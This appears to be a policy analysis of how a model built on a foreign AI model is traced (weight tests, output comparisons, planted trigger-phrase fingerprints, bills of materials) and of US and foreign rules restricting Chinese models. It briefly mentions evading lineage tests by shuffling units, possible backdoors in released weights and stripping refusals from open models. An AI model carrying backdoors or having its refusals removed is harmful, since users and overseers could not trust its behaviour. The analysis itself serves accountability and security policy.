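Even very heavy fine-tuning did not hide a model's origin. The tests linked Llemma, one of the 21 models, to Llama 2 despite 750 billion tokens of further training, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's own training. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French developer Mistral, came from Llama 2.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the basic test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, which doesn't make the model any worse. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test for the many modern models in which each hidden unit has two parts whose results are multiplied together. Anyone who shuffles the units has to move both parts together, or the model will stop working properly. The test matches the two models' units using the first part, matches them again using the second, and checks whether the pairings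 agree. It still detected descent after the researchers replaced and retrained single layers. Its output is not a guaranteed p-value, although it behaved like one on 141 independent model pairs, and a more skilled opponent might evade the test.

Merging can mean splicing in layers from another model or averaging several models' weights. The second test can examine layers separately, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1 Meta had kept when it made the smaller Llama 3.2 models. Averaging is harder to trace because it usually works only on models that share a base, so a test should reveal the family but may not show which models were averaged. If an American product matches a Chinese model, the tests also cannot show whether the product was built on that model or both descend from a third. The auditor would need release dates or training records to find out.

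These tests cannot detect distillation. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher because the two started from different weights. The tests would therefore link the Llama-based version of DeepSeek's R1 to Llama but not to DeepSeek, even though CrowdStrike found R1's political bias in that version.

### Comparing answers when the weights are closed

None of these tests would have worked on Composer 2 without Cursor's cooperation, because its weights are not public. Asking a model what it is doesn't help much, since it may repeat a name from its training text or follow hidden instructions from the vendor.

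Simple comparisons of output are also unreliable. Zhu and colleagues measured how much models differed from Llama 2 in the probabilities they gave to the next token. Code Llama, which Meta built from Llama 2, differed from it more than two independently trained models did. An investigator who relied on this measure could have wrongly concluded that those two models were built on Llama 2 and that Code Llama was not.

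Comparing the suspect model with a control group works better. In 2025 Ivica Nikolić and colleagues at the National University of Singapore sent the same prompts to a suspected derivative, its possible base and a set of unrelated models. They flagged the suspect if it agreed with the base more than the unrelated models did. Across more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the accusations were correct, and the method found 80% to 90% of the derivatives. The largest of these models had 4 billion parameters, compared with about a trillion for Kimi K2.5. Commercial products also add instructions and filters that change the answers. An output test with error rates like these might justify demanding a company's weights, but it would be a poor basis for a fine.

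A developer can make a model easier to trace by planting a fingerprint before release. The developer trains the model to give a particular answer to a secret phrase, and anyone who knows the phrase can later try it on a product they suspect was built on that model. Alibaba might do this to enforce a licence, but a foreign regulator could run the test only if Alibaba shared the phrase.

### Model cards, bills of materials and declarations

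Most buyers learn a model's origin from documents such as the model card, a page that describes the model's purpose, design and licence. NVIDIA, which hosts Kimi K2.5, states on the model's page that a third party developed it and links to the original card. On Hugging Face, uploaders can name the base model of a derivative. The platform's counts of Qwen derivatives depend largely on these entries, so they miss models whose uploaders leave the entry blank.

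Outside reviewers mostly check whether documentation exists. In the European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5*, for example, the reviewers found published weights but no training code, and did not try to confirm where the weights came from.

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program with their suppliers, versions and licences, so that a company can quickly find a faulty one. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI models. A useful entry for Composer 2 would name Kimi K2.5 and Moonshot, describe Cursor's further training and list Fireworks as the host. Software can fill in part of the list by recognising licence texts, and ScanCode LicenseDB, a database for this purpose, already includes Moonshot's modified licence. But customers can't scan a hosted product this way, because they don't receive its files.

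File hashes, short codes that change when a file changes, can show only whether a company is running the exact file that Moonshot published. Fine-tuning or compressing the weights changes the hash, so hashes cannot trace derivatives.

Customers and governments can also ask a company to declare which models it uses. In their April letter to Cursor, the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) asked how the company would tell customers the identity and country of origin of each model while it was processing their data. The committees later asked DoorDash for an inventory of its models with their developers, versions and modifications, according to HaystackID. Knowingly giving Congress false information in an investigation can be a crime, which makes declarations to Congress more reliable than an optional field on a website.

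Somebody still has to check them. South Korea's ministry had experts review the contestants' technical reports because it was giving those companies scarce chips, but an ordinary software buyer rarely has the skill or the access. A large customer could negotiate a contractual right to have an independent auditor inspect the model and run the weight tests in confidence. The auditor would also have to confirm that the product runs on the same weights the auditor received.

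### When does a derivative stop being foreign?

Everyone now agrees that Composer 2 came from Kimi, but that doesn't settle whether it is a Chinese model. A law could use at least three tests, and they give different answers:

| Test | Facts about Composer 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Origin: where did the weights start? | Cursor began with Kimi K2.5 | Chinese |
| Further training: who did most of the training? | Cursor puts its own share of the computing at about three-quarters | American, if the threshold is half |
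| Control: who can change, withdraw or monitor the model? | Cursor and its American host | American, unless the contract gives Moonshot such rights |

An origin test is the easiest to verify, at least for someone who has the weights. But a model's origin never changes, so an American company could spend years retraining a Chinese model on its own machines and the model would still legally count as Chinese under this test.

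A training test allows a model to change nationality, but the threshold is arbitrary. Cursor built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi file, and Cursor's *Composer* puts the company's own share of the computing for Composer 2.5 at 85%. If the law required 80%, Composer 2 would be Chinese and Composer 2.5 American. Only the company knows the real figures, and it could raise its share by training inefficiently. Counting changed weights would be even less useful, because Cursor's reinforcement learning updated all of them, so nothing would count as Kimi's however little each weight moved.

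A control test fits concerns about withdrawal, observation and later alteration, since Moonshot has no obvious way to withdraw, observe or alter Composer 2. But it doesn't cover whatever Moonshot put into the weights before release, so a defence ministry that fears backdoors has good reason to use an origin test. A company worried about losing service or exposing data should care more about control. A test based on training share suits a government that wants to build domestic expertise, as South Korea does. Naver's encoder would probably have passed a control test, because Naver held its own copy.

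Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, makes it harder to say which country a model comes from. The House committees' letter to Cursor cites American developers' accusations that Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with American models. If the accusations are true and a model takes on the nationality of the models it learned from, Moonshot's Kimi would be partly American.

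Cursor, which SpaceX has since bought and renamed Grok Build, has been training a larger model without an open-weight base, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*. That model should count as American under all three tests. But Cursor has also used earlier Composer models to set up the practice environments for training newer ones. If a Kimi-based model prepared the new model's training environments, Kimi contributed to it in a way that comparing weights would not reveal.

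## Which governments restrict foreign models, and what do the rules cover?

Lawmakers have mostly not settled whether a model built on a foreign model counts as foreign. Their rules usually name a developer, most often DeepSeek, and apply to government agencies and the companies that sell to them. In the United States and most other countries that restrict DeepSeek, an ordinary company may still download a Chinese model and build on it.

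### The American defence ban

The strictest American rule is section 1532 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual defence law that President Trump signed in December 2025. It requires the Pentagon to remove "covered" AI from its systems and devices, and it bars contractors from using it in their work for the department. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) lists the covered nations as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The act also keeps DeepSeek out of the intelligence agencies, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*.

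The ban clearly applies to DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High Flyer, but specialists read the rest of the section differently. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), a law firm's analysis, counts AI as covered if it comes from any of these developers:

- DeepSeek, High Flyer, or a company that High Flyer owns, funds or supports
- a company based in a covered nation or under its unmitigated ownership, control or influence
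- a company on the Consolidated Screening List, which combines several American export and sanctions lists
- a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in a database of AI laws, limits "covered artificial intelligence" to DeepSeek and High Flyer. It puts companies on the lists or under foreign influence in a separate category, "covered artificial intelligence companies". The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a ban on systems from covered nations in general, which is closer to Freshfields' reading. DeepSeek is covered under either reading, but the difference could decide whether a contractor may use Qwen, Kimi or GLM.

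The ban also covers self-hosted models, because the definition depends on who developed the AI. The defence secretary can grant waivers case by case. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* says these are limited to research, national security analysis and mission-critical functions, so a lower price would not justify one. Freshfields expects the Pentagon to make suppliers certify that they comply. A supplier that knowingly certifies falsely can be sued under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses.

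The act's 2027 successor was still a bill in June 2026. The House Armed Services Committee's draft would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities at the Pentagon. The Senate bill, as summarised by PolicyRisk, would order a plan to deal with power-grid equipment that foreign adversaries control. Neither provision would widen the ban on foreign models, though Congress often doesn't settle the final text until December.

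### Civilian agencies and the states

Civilian agencies have had their own ban since 2026, but it covers only DeepSeek. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered them to stop buying the company's products and to remove those they already had. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order includes "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". That clearly covers a chatbot that sends queries to DeepSeek's API, and probably covers a product containing fine-tuned DeepSeek weights. It is less clear whether it covers a model that was only trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

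DHS acted under a 2018 law on security risks in federal supply chains. A council of officials reviews a supplier and recommends what to do. DHS can then issue an order for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025). The official rule published on GovInfo extends such orders to private systems only where they apply to a federal contractor or subcontractor. Other businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

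The order is dated 24 July, but DHS did not publish it until 20 October. Agencies had 60 days to ask the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for an exception. If that period began in July, it ended on 22 September, before the order was public. Bot Mutiny notes that DHS did not say how to count the 60 days.

The order covers more than most of its evidence supports. Most of the reasons DHS gave concern DeepSeek's accounts, apps and servers in China, and do not apply to an agency that runs the weights on its own machines. DHS also said the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which would apply, but it raised this only as a possibility.

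The No Adversarial AI Act would extend the federal ban to models from every foreign adversary, with exceptions for purposes such as research and testing. The same council would keep a public list of those models. On 19 October, the bill's House sponsor, John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee on China, was still calling for Congress to pass it (House Select Committee on China, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. A narrower Senate proposal, *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* (Congress Docket), targets the DeepSeek application and its successors, which the DHS order already covers for civilian agencies.

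The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has a new contract clause that took effect on 19 October. It applies when an agency buys a language model or a product in which one is a material feature. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contractors' internal use of AI is exempt as long as the government neither receives nor accesses the tools. A supplier of office chairs can therefore use Qwen to answer its own staff's questions.

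The clause also has terms on a model's origin, ownership and foreign control. Contractors need not pass these terms on to subcontractors for a "fully open" model, whose weights, code and training data are all public. This exemption does not cover open-weight models. Hardly any leading model has public training data, so the exemption will help few suppliers. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that contractors must report a material violation within 72 hours.

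*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to an earlier draft of the clause because it might exclude open-source AI. Nvidia argued that obligations should depend on who handles the government's data rather than on who made the model. GSA partly agreed. Its final clause binds only subcontractors that handle government data but keeps the terms on foreign control.

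State governments moved earlier. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from government devices within weeks of R1's release in January 2025. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes Virginia's order as covering state employees, contractors using state equipment, and anyone on a state-run wireless network. A visitor who downloaded R1 over such a network would break the rule but could lawfully download the same file at home. Kansas put a similar ban into law in April 2025, which makes it harder to withdraw than a governor's order.

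The main American rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Who must comply | Apps and hosted access | Downloaded weights | Derivatives | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence act, section 1532 | Pentagon and its contractors | Covered | Covered | Unclear when another company made them | Contracts and the False Claims Act |
| DHS order | Civilian agencies and affected contractors | Covered | Probably covered | Covers products built on DeepSeek | Removal, unless CISA grants an exception |
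| GSA clause | Companies selling AI to agencies | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Contract terms |
| Virginia's order | State staff, contractors and users of state networks | Covered | Covered on state equipment and networks | Unclear | State control of devices and networks |

### What the two lists mean for a download

The US Entity List restricts exports to the companies on it. The Commerce Department added Zhipu in January 2025, so exporters need a licence to send it American chips, software or unpublished technology. The list does not apply when someone in the United States downloads GLM-5.2, because the weights are coming from Zhipu, not going to it. Using Zhipu's own API calls for more care, because a prompt containing unpublished technical data about an American product could count as an export to a listed company.

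The Pentagon's list names companies that it considers Chinese military companies operating in the United States. It added Alibaba in June 2026. The listing mainly affects the Pentagon's own purchases and does not stop Airbnb or anyone else from using Qwen. The Pentagon may not sign contracts with listed companies and, from 30 June 2027, may not buy their goods or services through other suppliers. It also may not contract with companies that hire lobbyists who also represent listed firms, and Law360's *New Chinese Lobbying Law Raises Q's For DOD Contractors* reports that suppliers are struggling to work out what the rule means.

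If Freshfields is right, both lists have a larger effect on defence suppliers, because section 1532 uses them to define its defence ban. The Entity List is part of the Consolidated Screening List, so Zhipu's listing would bring GLM under the ban, and Alibaba's place on the Pentagon's list would do the same for Qwen.

Treasury sanctions would go much further, because Americans generally may not do business with a company whose property the Treasury has blocked. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in the summer of 2026 to sanction Chinese companies that distil American models without permission.

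### The Commerce Department's unused power

The US government may not need a new law to restrict private companies' use of foreign models. A 2019 executive order lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information and communications technology from companies subject to a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, if it finds the risk unacceptable. Transactions include installing and using the technology, as well as buying it.

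The department has used this power in two ways that could also work for AI. In June 2024 it banned the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, because Russian law could force the company to help Russian intelligence and its software had deep access to users' machines. In January 2025 it restricted a category of products, connected-car technology from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. Just Security suggests that the department could name a developer such as Moonshot, or set rules for a class of models based on test results. It could stop American companies from hosting those models or sending traffic to Chinese APIs.

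Such a rule would work much better against hosting than against downloaded weights. The Kaspersky ban stopped new sales and then updates, and antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, whereas a downloaded copy of Qwen would keep working.

The courts might also object, because the power rests largely on an emergency law that does not let the president restrict imports of "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok. A company could argue that published weights are informational materials too, and no court has ruled on this.

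### The push for a wider ban

In 2025, Trump administration officials discussed four ways to discourage the use of Chinese models, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported in July 2026. The Commerce Department considered putting more Chinese labs on the Entity List and circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at open models. The National Security Agency and a White House cyber office considered a public warning. The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation stopped all four proposals.

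The Entity List controls exports to a company, not downloads from it, so one of Axios' sources overstated its reach in thinking that a listing would effectively cut off American access to the Chinese labs' models. A listing might still frighten customers, and it would complicate any technical cooperation between a Chinese lab and an American host.

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the idea of a ban. By then, some opponents of a ban had left the White House, including the adviser Sriram Krishnan. One source expected something "slower and more durable" than a formal ban, combining procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure on American users.

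The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* compares this with a prediction by Dean W. Ball, a strategist at OpenAI: "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off." Ball also warned against scaring off the largest cloud companies, because startups would then turn to less trustworthy hosts. The DHS order and the congressional letters to Airbnb and DoorDash fit the prediction, but they are not proof of coordination.

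Companies on both sides of the argument have a commercial interest in the outcome. David Sacks accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. Axios' source said that the labs or their allies proposed a ban on open-source models every three to five months. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain customers if cheap Chinese models disappeared. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that excellent open models "should be used", but Nvidia sells the chips that customers run them on.

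Technology companies published a letter supporting open-weight models on 27 July. Just Security criticises it for not mentioning China. The omission let the signatories defend openness without defending Chinese developers, but it meant the letter did not address the question officials were debating. In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, also asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that many industries benefit from them, partly through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

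### The distillation advisory

On 8 September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of copying American models through large-scale distillation. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), says the companies collected billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get round bans on Chinese customers, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies consider distillation the core of the companies' strategy, not a supplement to their own research.

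The accusations are specific, but some of the dates are odd. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but they list models released after that period, including GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). Perhaps the agencies meant a longer period and later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable was on sale for three days in June 2026 and again from 1 July, and K3 came out in July. This left time to use Fable's answers in the last stage of training, but hardly enough to build the whole model from them.

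None of this makes it illegal to use the six companies' models. The agencies advised American AI developers to watch for suspicious accounts, share information and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. An innocent customer whose heavy use looks suspicious could therefore get worse answers without knowing why. For companies that build on Kimi or Qwen, the main risk is that the accusations will become grounds for sanctions.

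### The House committees' report

On 20 November, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China published their investigation of Airbnb, Cursor and DoorDash. According to the *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), the committees examined where the models came from, how developers trained them and how companies acquired them. They also asked whether American open-weight models were good enough that companies would not have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

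The House Committee on Homeland Security lists among its findings that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want, and that China has begun to charge for the dependence it created. It points to new licences that make some large users negotiate separate agreements. According to Just Security, Kimi K3's licence has such a term for businesses that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year. A company that runs K3 only for its own work would not need an agreement with Moonshot under that term.

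The report makes 12 recommendations. Smalley mentions an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials, and systematic tests of Chinese models. The committees also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and out of sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

This last proposal would go well beyond current law. It could restrict a private electricity company that sells nothing to the government, and it might end the GSA clause's exemption for contractors' internal use. But most private companies would still be free to use Chinese models. The recommendations bind nobody unless Congress or the administration adopts them. The chairmen have also urged President Trump to support low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

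### Ban, test or leave alone?

Supporters of a ban want to act before replacing the models becomes expensive. The committees cite Huawei's equipment and drones from the Chinese company DJI, which police forces and farmers had widely adopted before Washington restricted new foreign-made drone models. Just Security adds that sensitive and ordinary uses are hard to separate, because a startup's code may later end up with a defence contractor. A ban would also address the risk of backdoors, which no test can rule out.

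A ban would have the least effect on the users officials worry about most, because hackers who already have the weights would ignore it. Law-abiding companies would lose a cheap tool that can also help them find flaws in their own software. The Decoder cites Hugging Face's view that open models can outperform commercial ones in cyber defence. Just Security calls for tougher measures against Chinese developers but opposes a rushed ban, because without published evidence it would look arbitrary to businesses and allies.

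A Just Security article proposes starting with testing. The government would publish evaluations of Chinese models and work with developers on standards that cover backdoors, political bias, and resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking. Cloud companies and large buyers would adopt the standards voluntarily, and agencies could later write them into contracts. The article estimates that regular testing by CAISI would cost $60 million a year. Political will may be a bigger obstacle than money. The author, a former State Department official, recalls that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

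The proposal meets a need, because customers get little help from the companies that host Chinese models. Microsoft said in 2025 that it had tested DeepSeek-R1 before offering it. It now states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft." It leaves the assessment to customers, and small companies can rarely do that work well.

Standards would also create a problem for American developers. Just Security calls for the same tests for every model and expects no current Chinese model to pass. But anyone can strip the refusals from any country's open-weight models, so a strict rule on misuse might exclude American ones. A test for alignment with a foreign adversary's views also wouldn't help a buyer in Brazil detect American bias.

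Opponents of restrictions are right that most companies have good reasons to use Chinese models and that American substitutes are limited. Their case is weakest for models hosted in China. Testing cannot remove the legal exposure of data on a Chinese server, so governments have good reason to keep their own data off these services without waiting for evidence of misuse. Defence ministries also have reason to avoid Chinese weights, which could contain backdoors. For a travel company that runs Qwen on its own machines, published tests would be more useful than a ban.

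### Restrictions on DeepSeek outside the United States

Other governments reacted to DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release, mostly because of the app. Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek on 30 January 2025 to stop processing Italians' data, after the company had replied that European law did not apply to it. The order binds DeepSeek and not its users, so an Italian company that runs R1 on its own servers does not break it.

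The same regulator had forced OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023, also over privacy. In early 2025, India's finance ministry told staff to keep both ChatGPT and DeepSeek off office devices. These rules treat American and Chinese services as the same kind of risk, which few American rules do.

Taiwan and Australia restricted DeepSeek on security grounds. Taiwan barred it from government agencies, public schools, state-owned companies and critical infrastructure. Australia ordered federal bodies to remove all DeepSeek products, applications and web services from their systems, but left private citizens free to use them.

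South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 over data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times. DeepSeek also agreed with the privacy regulator to suspend new downloads of its app. The website and existing installations of the app kept working, and downloads resumed in April after the company changed its privacy terms.

Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google in June 2025 to consider removing the app from their German stores. This method needs no cooperation from the developer, but it affects only the app.

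The Czech Republic distinguishes most clearly between services and weights. In July 2025 it banned DeepSeek's products from public administration, after the national cybersecurity agency warned about data transfers to China. Its warning excluded open models that run locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers. A Czech ministry may therefore be allowed to use weights that an American agency would probably have to remove.

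| Government | Who must comply | What the rule covers | Self-hosted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | DeepSeek | Processing of Italians' data | Not covered |
| Taiwan | Public bodies and critical infrastructure | Use of DeepSeek's AI | Unclear |
| Australia | Federal bodies | Products, applications and web services | Probably covered |
| South Korea | Ministries | Use on government computers | Unclear |
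| Czech Republic | Public administration | Products and services | Exempt without contact with DeepSeek's servers |

### China's rule on base models

China restricts foreign models through a general registration system. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, a company that offers the public a service that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies that built on someone else's base model were to choose a registered one. The standard does not mention nationality, but foreign developers would have to satisfy China's censors for their models to qualify.

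China's rule affects hosted services, apps and derivatives. A startup in Shanghai that fine-tuned Llama for a public chatbot would have trouble under the standard even if it ran the weights on its own servers. Regulators can withhold registration, order a service to stop, or have access to foreign services blocked. Apple chose Alibaba as a partner for AI features on iPhones in China, where OpenAI does not offer its models.

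The 2023 rules do not cover companies and research institutes that use AI internally without offering it to the public. A factory in China can therefore run an American open-weight model, although Chinese law is much stricter than American law about which models a consumer chatbot may be built on.

### A defence supplier that fine-tunes Qwen

Suppose a company in Ohio makes wiring for navy ships. It downloads Qwen3, fine-tunes it on its own manuals and runs it on its own servers. One assistant built on the model drafts maintenance instructions that the company delivers to the Navy, and another answers employees' questions about holidays.

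A private company can legally download Alibaba's free model. The Entity List doesn't restrict the download, and neither does Alibaba's place on the Pentagon's list. The DHS order doesn't apply because it concerns DeepSeek and civilian agencies.

On Freshfields' reading of section 1532, Qwen is covered AI for two reasons, because Alibaba is based in China and because it is on the Pentagon's list. On AGORA's narrower reading, Qwen falls outside that definition, but the company would still have to check the Pentagon's guidance and its own contract for rules on other Chinese developers. A careful supplier would assume that the wider reading applies until the Navy's contracting officer confirms otherwise in writing.

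The company could not safely rely on its control over the model or on the American servers as a defence. Because it fine-tuned the model, it might argue that it developed the final version itself and that Alibaba has no access to it. But the law is meant to keep Chinese AI out of defence work, and fine-tuning would leave most of Alibaba's work in place.

The ban would cover the assistant that drafts the Navy's instructions, since that is plainly contract work. The holiday assistant would be allowed if the ban covers only contract work, as Freshfields describes it. But WilmerHale says that no contractor will be allowed to use these tools, so the company should get legal advice before keeping the holiday assistant.

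Suppose the company certifies that it uses no covered AI, and a court later finds that it knew this was false. If the Navy had to spend $50,000 rewriting the instructions, the company could owe $150,000. If the court decided that the whole $2 million contract was worthless to the Navy, the company could owe $6 million. It would also owe penalties for each false claim. Reckless disregard of the truth would be enough to make the company liable, but an honest mistake would not.

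The company could avoid most of this by moving the Navy work to an American open-weight model and retraining it on the same manuals. It would need to check the new model's history as well as its name. The ban would still cover the Llama-based version of R1, for example, because DeepSeek developed it. The company would also have to check its programmers' coding tools, since some, like Composer 2, are built on a Chinese model.

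## What has using a rival's models cost countries diplomatically?

American law could force the Ohio supplier to replace Qwen, but it does not bind foreign governments. Washington can still reward or punish those governments for the technology they use, mainly through access to American chips and investment. If building on a foreign model amounted to taking a side, some government should by now have gained or lost something as a result. The public record is short, and it is hard to interpret because the models usually came with chips, data centres or money that mattered to the rival powers regardless of the models.

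### Malaysia's announcement

On 19 May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, launched a national AI system. Her prepared speech promised 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by 2026 and a model from DeepSeek, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025). Domino Theory quotes her calling the launch "a national declaration". The system was tiny. Developing Telecoms describes it as a cloud run by a Malaysian company, Skyvast, with eight Huawei Ascend chips and a copy of DeepSeek's open model.

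W.Media's *Malaysia caught in crosshairs of US* reports Teo's argument that the project would give Malaysia sovereignty over its AI by adapting DeepSeek and keeping the servers and data in the country. She was largely right about the downloaded model, but the chips would have left Malaysia dependent on Huawei for replacements and support.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded the next day that "the full Chinese stack is here". His point was mostly about American policy, and he cited the speech to justify repealing the Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule (Fortune, 2025). Within a day Teo's office retracted her remarks about Huawei without giving a reason. Huawei then said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia (Malay Mail, 2025). The trade ministry said the project was not a government initiative (Kamil, 2025), and the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, called Malaysia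 "fiercely independent".

The chips explain the retraction better than the model does. A week earlier, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules, and no such rule applied to DeepSeek's weights. Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei but not those about DeepSeek. However, the trade ministry distanced the government from the whole project, so the model may have added to the embarrassment.

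Washington announced no penalty against Malaysia at the time. The November 2026 chip rule did make it harder for Malaysia to buy American chips, but its stated aim was to keep them from reaching China.

### G42 and K2 Think

In November 2023 the New York Times reported on ties between G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Chinese companies including Huawei. Weeks later G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company was winding those ties down. He explained that it could not deepen its American partnerships and also do much more with its Chinese ones (Fortune, 2023).

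The decision was less voluntary than Xiao made it sound. Bloomberg's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024) revealed that G42 had reached an understanding with the Commerce Department in 2023 to reduce its presence in China or face possible punishment. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in the company. GZERO Media quotes Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, on the principle behind the deal: "you cannot be both in China's camp and our camp".

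The G42 case is the clearest example of Washington using both a threat and a reward, but it was not about models. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) objected to G42's ties to Chinese military companies, state-owned enterprises and intelligence services. It also accused Xiao of running a network of companies that developed technology with military uses. Hardly anyone outside China was building on Chinese models in 2023, so American officials had little reason to raise them.

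They had a reason two years later, in September 2025, when the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi and G42 launched K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters (MBZUAI and G42, 2025). K2 Think is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2, but Dataconomy (2025) reported the day after the launch that its developers had started from another Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. G42 had dropped Chinese partners to satisfy Washington and was now promoting a flagship Emirati model built on Chinese weights.

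The release had no visible consequences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the export of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to G42 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). In January 2026 the UAE joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology grouping. In July the Commerce Department moved the UAE into the same export category as long-standing NATO allies.

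Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that only approved companies can get the chips on the new terms. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* is therefore too broad in describing the result as almost unrestricted access to American AI technology.

Just Security suggests that the UAE's support in the war with Iran helped it win these favours, as perhaps did the Trump family's financial ties to G42's royal owner. It adds that the UAE offered no visible concessions on its relationship with China. The case shows at most that using a Qwen-based model did not prevent the favours, not that Washington approved of the model.

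Even that conclusion needs some care, because a private condition about models is possible. The chip approvals came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements" that the department has not published, and The Edge Singapore reports that the wider agreements included terms against diverting technology to America's adversaries.

In January 2026 MBZUAI announced K2 Think V2, which is built on the institute's own base model, and called it "fully sovereign" (MBZUAI, 2026). The institute may only have wanted the prestige of a home-grown model, but the change also removed a possible source of friction with Washington. The first chip approval came while K2 Think was still built on Qwen, a Chinese model, so G42 evidently did not have to give up Qwen first.

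### What has Washington asked of its partners?

American diplomats began raising Chinese models systematically in April 2026, when the State Department sent a cable to its posts around the world. The cable told diplomats to speak to foreign officials about Chinese companies' distillation of American models, according to GDN Online's *State Department orders warning over AI IP theft*. It named companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. According to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*, the cable's stated purpose was to warn of the risks of using such models and to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up". It attached no penalty for governments that ignored the warning.

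Pax Silica is more formal but commits its members to very little. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, critical minerals and AI. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members encourage cooperation on technologies including "frontier foundation models" and agree on the need to reduce "excessive dependencies". The text does not mention China or exclude any model, so a member can use Qwen without violating the declaration.

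Singapore signed on to Pax Silica in December 2025, within weeks of releasing a version of SEA-LION built on Qwen. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries as members, plus the European Union and Taiwan, and notes criticism that the initiative is non-binding and unfocused.

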